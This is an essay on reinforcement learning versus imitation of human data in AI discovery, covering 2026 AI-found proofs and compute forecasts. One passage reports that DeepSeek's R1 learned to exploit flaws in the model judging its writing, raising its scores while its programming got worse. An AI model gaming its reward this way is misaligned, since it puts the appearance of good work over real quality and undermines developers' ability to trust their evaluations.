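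The last stage in the table helps when ordinary search isn't enough. If the chance of proving a theorem directly is close to zero, AlphaProof may still prove a special case or a simpler version. Training on these variants can then enable it to prove the original theorem. With 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of the past IMO problems in its test, which excluded geometry. With 500 TPU-days per problem and training on variants, it solved 58.3%.

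At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each one it solved. Experts also translated the problems into Lean, and a Gemini model generated candidate answers to the four that required an answer. The candidates included the correct answer to each of these problems. AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong candidates and proved the correct answer to three of the four.

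Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a known, fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics also creates new ones. Other AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, but AlphaProof's Olympiad results can't show whether its method would have led to those proofs.

### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

Training R1-Zero with RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had reported about 2.7 million for pretraining the base model, so RL added about 4%. RL's share has since grown in at least some systems. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing firm's article, reports that the coding company Cursor used more computation for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model.

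The article presents this as a general change at leading laboratories, but one coding model isn't enough to show that. Epoch AI says little data is available on scaling up RL, and leading developers rarely publish how they divide their computation.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments on small models to estimate the best division of computation between pretraining and RL. As model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from about 20% to 28%. Leading models are far larger, so extending the trend to them would be guesswork. Even if RL used as much computation as pretraining, the total would only double, a small change compared with the 14 orders of magnitude between the largest training runs and the evolution anchor.

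### What people still supply

The largest human contribution to these systems is in the starting weights. R1-Zero, Absolute Zero and AlphaProof all began with networks pretrained on existing text or code, and none of these experiments shows that RL would have worked from random weights.

The language the models reason in also came from people. R1-Zero sometimes switched between Chinese and English within one solution, probably because most of its pretraining text was in those two languages. DeepSeek added a reward for using one language consistently when it trained R1. The reward made the reasoning easier to read, but slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model. RL on correct answers doesn't require readable reasoning, so that preference has to come from the developers.

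People also have to choose the problems. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 math questions, along with programming, science and logic problems, but left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. The choice of checker determined what the model could practice. AlphaProof could train on proofs only because people had built Lean and its library.

Making a checker can take a lot of human knowledge even when a machine does much of the work. For one set of programming problems, DeepSeek had a language model write the tests. The team then ran existing solutions against the tests, discarded any test that a correct solution failed, and kept those of the rest that caught incorrect solutions.

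Tasks such as writing have no exact test, so DeepSeek trained another model to judge how helpful an answer was. R1 learned to exploit that model's flaws. As training went on, R1's scores from the judge rose while its results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of RL.

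## Discovery by trial and error, and the case for leaving human data out

R1 could exploit the model that judged its writing because that model was a poor test of good writing. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it, thinks a reliable test is what separates discovery from imitation. In a talk in June 2026, he described discovery as a process with three steps:

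1. **Variation:** produce different options.
2. **Evaluation:** test them.
3. **Selective retention:** keep the ones that work and build on them.

According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton sees the same steps of producing variants, testing them and keeping the good ones in evolution, planning, the scientific method and RL. Supervised learning, which includes pretraining, lacks the testing step. A language model can produce many variants of an idea, but without testing them it can't tell which ones to keep. Sutton thinks that when such a model's output is good, the credit usually belongs to the human source material. Really new output goes beyond that material, and if the question was factual, people call it a hallucination.

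A person can supply the missing evaluation step, for example by picking the best of several generated images, and so can a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. Sutton therefore credits several existing systems with true discovery, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All three began with human data, so his criticism applies to models that don't evaluate their own output, not to everything built on imitation.

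Even a pure imitator can produce something new and correct by combining facts from different writers. But it can't safely build on the result unless it can tell that result from an equally fluent mistake.

Human text can teach a model some ways to tell the difference. Textbooks often show people checking their answers, so a model that guesses that 8,633 is 89 × 97 may also have learned to check by multiplying the two numbers. Imitation might supply all three of Sutton's steps, at least weakly, when checking an idea takes only reasoning or calculation, but it can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

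### Three proofs from autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for discoveries that go beyond human text, because mathematicians know which problems are open and a computer can check a formal proof. AI systems proved dozens of well-known conjectures in the autumn of 2026.

One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables and constraints. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, only one value of the other satisfies it. Some games allow almost all constraints to hold at once, and others allow almost none. Khot conjectured that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard if the variables can take enough different values. An efficient method for doing so would then also solve thousands of other problems that most researchers believe have no efficient solution. The conjecture implies that for many optimization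 problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI released the proof on October 6 with a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. Proofs in this field often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down an answer so that a test can catch errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz found that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than using the familiar "long code" or "short code". She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI, partly because it used earlier results without explaining how they got around known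 obstacles.

Human researchers were also active in the field, however. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumors of an AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

The matrix multiplication exponent is a clearer case of a model departing from what its sources believed. The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω is below 3, and by 2025 researchers had lowered the best known bound to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson says it takes a completely different approach from earlier methods. Shpilka (2026) gave an outside account of the method that same month in *Exposition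 of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. This contradicts a long-standing conjecture that ω is 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence in that conjecture. He hadn't expected that proving any lower bound above 2 would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. A model that reproduced expert opinion would have favored 2, and averaging over many experts wouldn't have helped, because they shared the same mistaken guess.

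The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and then extended to complex numbers s. The values of s where the function equals zero determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that, apart from one well-understood family, all of these zeros have real part ½. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

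People contributed more to this proof than to most of OpenAI's. Alpöge says he started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it toward one where he hoped to combine two ideas (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He also says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In August, an unreleased Claude model had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic says this result drew on decades of mathematicians' research. People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it.

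A new theorem doesn't always require radically new ideas. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a result that mathematicians had not expected without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the paper presenting the proof describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together, although it also develops a new technique. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams thinks it is too early to tell whether Alpöge's proof contains either. So far, Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof is better evidence that AI has invented something unfamiliar.

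### How the systems searched

OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models and somewhat more about how they searched. The fullest account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about a proof from September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The model proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which means that the equations break down. The search went as follows:

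1. OpenAI gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
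4. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put them into new prompts.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents arrived at a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

The search included all three of Sutton's steps. The groups supplied variation, and the new prompts kept what looked useful, much as FunSearch restarted weak populations with good programs from stronger ones. Evaluation is harder to identify. Lean verified the finished proof, but during the first 88 hours the agents and the researchers had to decide which unfinished ideas deserved more work. They could test some of these with code. For the rest, the search probably relied on the model's judgment of whether an argument was promising, which it must have learned in training.

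The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If each token took 10^13 FLOP, a generous guess for a large model, writing them took about 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the computation in the largest known training runs. By this estimate, even a search with 10,000 agents added little to the computation used to train the model.

Most of the October results took far less. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 million to 20 million tokens.

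Those figures exclude the failed attempts. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or one for every 11 attempts. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each result required about 32 hours of computation. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as complete solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases.

Checking the results was also important, because the model's own judgment was sometimes wrong. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others.

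### What the proofs leave open about imitation

These results show that a system that starts from human text can go beyond it. Nobody could have trained a model to copy a proof that ω is 9/4, because no such proof existed and most experts believed ω had a different value. A model trained only to imitate human text might not have found the proof, but developers of leading models also use RL on problems with checkable answers.

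OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that could measure how much imitation contributed. Nobody gave the same problems, tools and computation to a system that wasn't pretrained on human text. People also wrote the problem statements, and the Navier–Stokes agents could read the mathematical literature while they worked. OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from Alpöge's and his collaborator's use of its products helped improve the model.

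Pretraining was probably essential in practice, because RL needs some successes to reward. But this shows only that the model needed some way to get started. A system might instead have learned formal mathematics from Lean's rules, beginning with trivial theorems and then setting itself harder ones. If that worked, it might need more or less computation than pretraining, and the 2026 proofs provide no basis for comparison.

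A more informative experiment would control the model's training data. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

### Models trained only on old text

Many of the ingredients of general relativity already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the 19th century. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein used this discrepancy to test his equations in 1915, and a model could do the same. Text from that time therefore contains ideas to vary and at least one good way to test the results.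 Einstein still needed several years, and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to combine the ingredients.

Researchers have begun to train models of this kind, though none is close to passing Hassabis's test. Ranke-4B, by a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, has 4 billion parameters. Each version learned from about 80 billion tokens of text, and the earliest version's text ends in 1913. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 450 times as much. The amount of surviving text from before 1911 limits how large a useful model can be, so if such a model fails the test, the cause might be too little data rather than a general limit of imitation.

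In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, and asked it to write others. This test resembles Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra. Talkie solved far fewer problems than a similar model trained on modern web pages, and its successes were mostly one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was shown a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by replacing addition with subtraction.

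That is a sensible use of an idea that wasn't in the model's training data, but it is very far from inventing programming. Talkie is also small compared with the models that proved theorems in 2026, and much of its training text came from imperfect scans of old books and newspapers.

Later knowledge can leak into old text. A scanned book may have the wrong date or a modern introduction, and an early version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Prompts can also leak the answer, because the people who write them know it. Asking a 1911 model whether gravity might be a property of curved space gives away the main idea. Further training can also leak later knowledge if a modern model writes the examples or grades the answers.

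If these problems can be solved, researchers could use old-text models to measure what human data contributes to a discovery. They could train one model on everything up to 1911 and another on the same text without geometry, then compare how much search each needs to make the discovery. The result would still apply only to systems that begin with some human text.

### Sutton's case against starting from human text

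In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton took a stronger position than in his 2026 talk. He thinks language models are the wrong starting point, even for systems that will later learn from experience.

Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a reasonable initial idea of how to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and RL can improve it from there. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a guess about something, and that next-token prediction doesn't define a right thing to say. In RL, the right action is the one that leads to more reward, so a learner can test what people have told it. A language model in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether its output was right.

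Patel pointed out that models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL gave them the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, where finding a proof resembles planning. He thinks the physical world is different because a learner there has to find out what its actions do. The 2026 proofs are compatible with both views, since they all come from a field where a computer can work out the consequences of an idea.

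Sutton's other argument comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes how AI researchers repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their systems. General methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those systems. Chess and Go are two of his examples. He told Patel that researchers could start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, and that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that people become psychologically committed to the human-knowledge approach.

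AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern better than AlphaStar and Diplodocus, which both benefited from human games. Sutton's explanation is also about researchers, not networks. If he is right, pretraining is harmful mainly because it distracts people from building something better, and comparing trained models would not reveal that harm.

### Do children learn by imitation?

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Patel said that children copy the sounds their mothers make and later copy more complicated skills. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of which muscles to move. In his view, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trial and error, and supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature".

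Patel brought up Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, according to which young seal hunters have to imitate their elders before they can improve on what they copied. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. He said anyone who understood a squirrel would be very close to understanding human intelligence.

Learning can involve both imitation and trial and error. A child who copies a word hears the target sound but has to experiment to find the mouth movements that produce it. A language model has an easier task, because its training text includes the exact token it should have produced.

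They disagree largely about which part of intelligence is hard to obtain. If Moravec was right that perception and movement were the hardest parts of intelligence to evolve, Sutton has good reason to start by trying to build a machine with a squirrel's abilities. But language models learned to prove theorems, which squirrels can't do, before anyone had built such a machine.

### Imitation as very short-horizon RL

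Patel described next-token prediction as "very short-horizon RL", in which the model predicts a token and training then adjusts the model based on the actual token.

Suppose a model assigns the actual next token, x, a probability of p(x). If it picks a token at random from its distribution and earns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is p(x). RL changes the parameters in the direction that increases this reward fastest:

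∇p(x) = p(x) × ∇log p(x)

Next-token training follows ∇log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives the real token and ∇ is the direction and rate of steepest increase. For a single token, RL changes the parameters in the same direction on average, but its average update is p(x) times as large. If the model gives the real token a probability of one in 1,000, the average RL signal is only a thousandth as strong. This is because the model rarely guesses the right token under RL, while next-token training provides it every time.

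Patel's comparison is therefore sound for one token, and it also shows why imitation is the better way to begin. It doesn't fully answer Sutton's objection that predicting tokens has no effect on the tokens that come next. During pretraining, the text continues the same way whether the model guessed well or badly. A model has to act to learn about consequences, the way a chess player can learn from losing a piece and having to play on without it.

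### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton set out a plan for such systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect developers to run out of high-quality human data and think imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. The agents they propose would learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience, act in the world as well as in conversation, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

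The rewards would also come from results. If an expert rates cake recipes just by reading them, a system can learn only what the expert already believes. It can find a recipe the expert would have rejected if people eat the cakes and say how they taste. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on results grounded. These can still involve human opinions, as long as people report what happened to them rather than predict it.

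Silver and Sutton also worry about models that learn to reason by imitating people. A system trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Each advance required experiments whose results contradicted what people believed. But their leading example of the new approach, AlphaProof, began with human proofs and then generated far more of its own. Their paper therefore makes a strong case for moving beyond human data, but a weaker one for never using it.

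In 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion to build a "superlearner" that would discover knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human data. Another new company, Oak Lab, shares its name with Sutton's Oak architecture. The Decoder describes Oak as a design for agents that start with no specialist knowledge, act, get feedback and form increasingly abstract concepts, then learn more by building on the useful ones. Sutton says Oak first needs a reliable method of continual learning.

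His group has made some progress on that. In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. As the network gradually lost its ability to learn, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a simpler linear model achieves. Their remedy, which kept the network able to learn new tasks, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the units, choosing those that contribute least. In Sutton's terms, the resets provide variation, and the measure of each unit's usefulness determines what the network retains. The pictures came with human labels, so the method helps with continual learning in general, not only with learning from experience.

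In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and others at Google DeepMind applied trial and error to the learning algorithm itself. They had populations of agents play 57 Atari games while a second learning process adjusted the agents' learning rule. The resulting rule did better on these games than RL algorithms designed by people, and it also worked well on games not used in the search. Patel thinks evolution found a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself, and this search is closer to that than pretraining is. But people supplied the games, their scores and the architecture of the networks.

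### The cost of relearning everything

After the interview, Patel wrote an essay comparing human data to fossil fuel, an analogy he took from Ilya Sutskever. The supply is finite, but using it isn't a mistake, because people needed a cheap, plentiful fuel to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel accepts that AlphaGo Zero became stronger without human games. He reads this as evidence that human data stops being very helpful once there is enough computation, not that it is actively harmful.

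This is a fair reading of the Go results, although they don't rule out some harm from training on human data. A model trained on human text could in principle be slower to find an unfamiliar idea, much as the model in *Mutation Without Variation* kept returning to familiar code.

Andrew Trask, who leads the nonprofit OpenMined, objects to how much work it would take to relearn everything that people already know. AlphaGo Zero could do this for Go because the game is easy to simulate, but most of what people know comes from things that are harder to simulate. A drug trial or a growing season takes about as long for a machine as for a person, and running many experiments at once doesn't shorten one that takes ten years.

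Some experience is also dangerous to gather. To rediscover how to prepare bitter manioc without human data, a system would need to feed people badly prepared roots and wait years for the harm to appear, or first rediscover enough chemistry to test for cyanide.

Sutton's own account of prior knowledge suggests a more efficient approach. He told Patel that people can give a learner knowledge as long as the learner has a goal to check it against. A system that had read the Tukanoan recipe could start by following it, then measure the cyanide after each step and find out whether a less toxic variety of manioc needs every step.

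## Estimating training compute from imitation instead of evolution

If developers can start from what people already know, a forecast of training cost doesn't have to include the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. The route through human data costs

imitation + whatever search remains afterwards

The first part is easier to estimate, because researchers have measured how a model's predictions of human text improve with scale.

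In 2020, Cotra considered extrapolating from the performance of existing models, but it was unclear which measure to use. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed measuring how much text a judge has to read to tell the model from a person. Their employer, Epoch AI, calls this method the Direct Approach.

### How much text a judge needs

The method uses a model's excess loss, the part of its average loss that is left after subtracting the entropy of human text.

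Imagine an ideal judge who knows what probability people and the model each give to every possible next token. The judge begins with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the human probability of that token divided by the model's. If a person did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises by the excess loss per token, on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about

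ln 100 / excess loss ≈ 4.6 / excess loss

tokens, with the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

A scaling law supplies the excess loss. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

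loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant, 1.69, estimates the entropy of the text, and the other two terms are the excess. The team's largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its excess loss was

0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 0.247 nats per token

An ideal judge would need about 19 tokens, or one short sentence, to recognize human text with odds of 100 to 1. (If Chinchilla wrote the text, the evidence would build up at a different rate, which the training loss doesn't measure. A model that drifts off course in its own writing might give itself away sooner.)

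People are much worse than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person draws the same conclusions, but more slowly by a constant factor. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff estimated this factor at about 53, with a 70% range of 10 to 290. With a factor of 53, a person would need about 1,000 tokens to tell human text from Chinchilla's.

### Extrapolating to a scientific paper

The next step is to find how much training would make the required text as long as a demanding task. Epoch AI chose writing a scientific paper, because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth considerably. It put the average paper at about 5,600 tokens. For a judge 53 times slower than ideal to need a whole paper, the excess loss has to fall to

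53 × 4.6 / 5,600 ≈ 0.044 nats per token

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the scaling law also gives the combination of parameters and tokens that reaches this loss with the least compute.

The answer depends heavily on the formula's coefficients. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the coefficients too much, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The refitted formula is

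loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

and it gives quite different results:

| | Published formula | Refitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's excess loss | 0.25 nats | 0.16 nats |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 19 | 29 |
| Training tokens for the paper-length test | 1,300 trillion | 44 trillion |
| Training compute for the paper-length test | 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Increase in compute to double the text length | 90 times | 50 times |

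The two estimates of the compute needed for the paper-length test differ by a factor of 50. The largest training runs of 2026 have already used enough compute, according to the refitted formula.

The two formulas' estimates of the entropy of human text also differ by 0.12 nats, almost three times the excess loss that the test allows. The method therefore measures a small difference from a baseline that is itself uncertain. One commenter on Barnett's proposal objected that the constant needn't be the entropy of text. It is the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach with unlimited scale, and a different architecture might reach a lower loss.

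More careful fitting wouldn't remove all of this uncertainty. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for formulas that fitted each set at least as well as the one found by the standard method. When extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest run, the formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computation they required for the same loss. Part of this spread came from poor optimization, but on artificial data even formulas within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75. The paper-length test extrapolates much further, to 1,300 times Chinchilla's computation with one formula and over 60,000 times with the other.

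The formula's advice on how to divide a training budget between parameters and tokens has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it, though dividing a budget well doesn't require knowing the entropy of text to two decimal places.

### The estimate and why it is an upper bound

A single average paper may be too easy a test, so Epoch AI used a range of lengths, with 80% of the probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. At the middle of this range, about 21,000 tokens, the published formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP and the refitted one gives about 10^30. In 2023, Barnett thought a transformative model would most likely take between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of the time, and that 10^40 was a reasonable hard upper bound. His central range is 6 to 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

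Epoch AI combined its distribution with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The resulting model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. The median was 2036 when Epoch AI first released the model in May 2023. Epoch AI presents the model as an extrapolation of trends, not as its researchers' overall opinion.

The bound relies on the idea that a program is competent if its behavior can't be told apart from a competent person's. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level. But a program can also play brilliantly and be easy to recognize. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became stronger than a network that imitated people better. Close imitation is therefore sufficient for competence but not necessary,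 and another method may use less compute.

To allow for this, Epoch AI moved its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest run at the time. It multiplied their distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. The method doesn't determine this factor, so Epoch AI chose 5/7 based on its judgment of how loose the bound is.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach and summarized its output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on scaling laws continuing to hold. He was less happy with the model of the human judge, because judges who knew they were too cautious could draw stronger conclusions, and he thought real judges would sometimes take evidence to point the wrong way. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest an experiment that could help settle this, in which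 people reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

### Does low excess loss mean high ability?

The loss counts every token equally, regardless of importance. An excess of 0.044 nats per token adds up to about 244 nats over a 5,600-token paper. That excess could come entirely from slight differences in punctuation and word choice. In that case, the model was already competent at a much higher loss, and the upper bound is far too high. The excess could also come from 53 tokens where the writer was certain of the right word and the model gave it a probability of only 1%. If those tokens were the important steps in the argument, the paper would be worthless. The slow judge is supposed to find both papers equally hard to tell from human ones, so the upper bound could also be too low.

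The kind of text also matters, because Hoffmann's formula describes general internet text and the test is about science. Another commenter pointed out that developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. Training on more web pages might keep lowering the average loss without teaching a model any more science.

A convincing paper also doesn't prove that its author can do research, because a model can write a plausible results section without running an experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, so the judge could repeat the experiment. But a slowdown factor measured on people who only read wouldn't apply to such a judge. Sempere raises a related doubt, that text reporting a discovery may not fit the method's assumption that language is a process with stable long-run statistics.

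Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and ability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics with only about 4% more compute than its base model had used. By the scaling law, 4% more pretraining would hardly have changed the loss. Training for correct answers also tends to make models slightly worse at predicting what people write. These results are consistent with an upper bound, but they suggest that reaching a given ability can take much less compute than perfecting the imitation. A forecast based on pretraining alone also leaves out the compute needed for the search that remains after imitation.

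### How much human text is left

Data is a limit as well as computation, since the published formula requires 1,300 trillion training tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their revised version (2024) moved the date to 2028, after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than collections of books and papers, and that models could usefully train on the same text several times.

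The revised estimate starts from the pages in Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each factor raises the median to 510 trillion tokens. The team assumed that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that repeating it can make it worth up to five times as much. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

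Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this stock of text would support a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and they gave an 80% chance that developers would reach that limit between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers divide their computation between model size and text. Many use a smaller model and more text than the scaling law recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The stock would run out in 2027 if developers used 5 times the recommended tokens per parameter, and in 2025 if they used 100 times.

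The largest training runs of late 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the compute this stock could support. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, the largest runs would reach that size in about two and a half years. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock.

Developers are nevertheless looking for more text. TMTPost's *AI Companies Are Buying Up Old Books in Bulk* (2026), a Chinese news article from July, reports orders of 1,000 to 1 million books at a time and a fivefold rise in booksellers' sales within months. The shortage is greater in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

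The scaling law also implies a limit to pure imitation on this stock of text. Even if unlimited parameters reduced the second term to zero, the third term would leave an excess of 0.036 nats with 300 trillion tokens by the published formula, or 0.011 by the refitted one. The slow human judge would then need about 6,700 or 23,000 tokens, respectively, to distinguish the model's text from human text. These are the lengths of about one and four average papers. To pass a longer test, a model would need other data or a method that learns more from the same text.

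Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find a way around the limit. The alternatives differ a lot in how much they could add:

- **Private text.** Including messages and closed platforms could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. This would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using people's private messages would seriously violate their privacy.
- **Paid writers.** Ten million people typing full time could produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.
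- **Text written by models.** The supply is almost unlimited. It works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, while uncritical copying risks model collapse.
- **Experience.** Systems could learn from experiments and from acting in the world, which the team thinks will become necessary if AI is to surpass what people know about it.

The last two involve search as well as imitation. If human text becomes scarce while available compute keeps growing, more of the compute used for training will probably shift from imitation to search.

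### The 2020 anchors seen from 2026

Cotra originally forecast that transformative AI would arrive in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that this now looks about 20 years too late, and that the main mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve.

Forecasters often measure progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of the model, expected this to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to later figures from Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with more computation contributing a factor of about 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of three. Over five years, the expected rate gives about 600-fold growth and the rate from Epoch's figures gives 140,000-fold. When John Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it predicted 2030.

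Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward a transformative model would be slower, and wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the forecast. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain.

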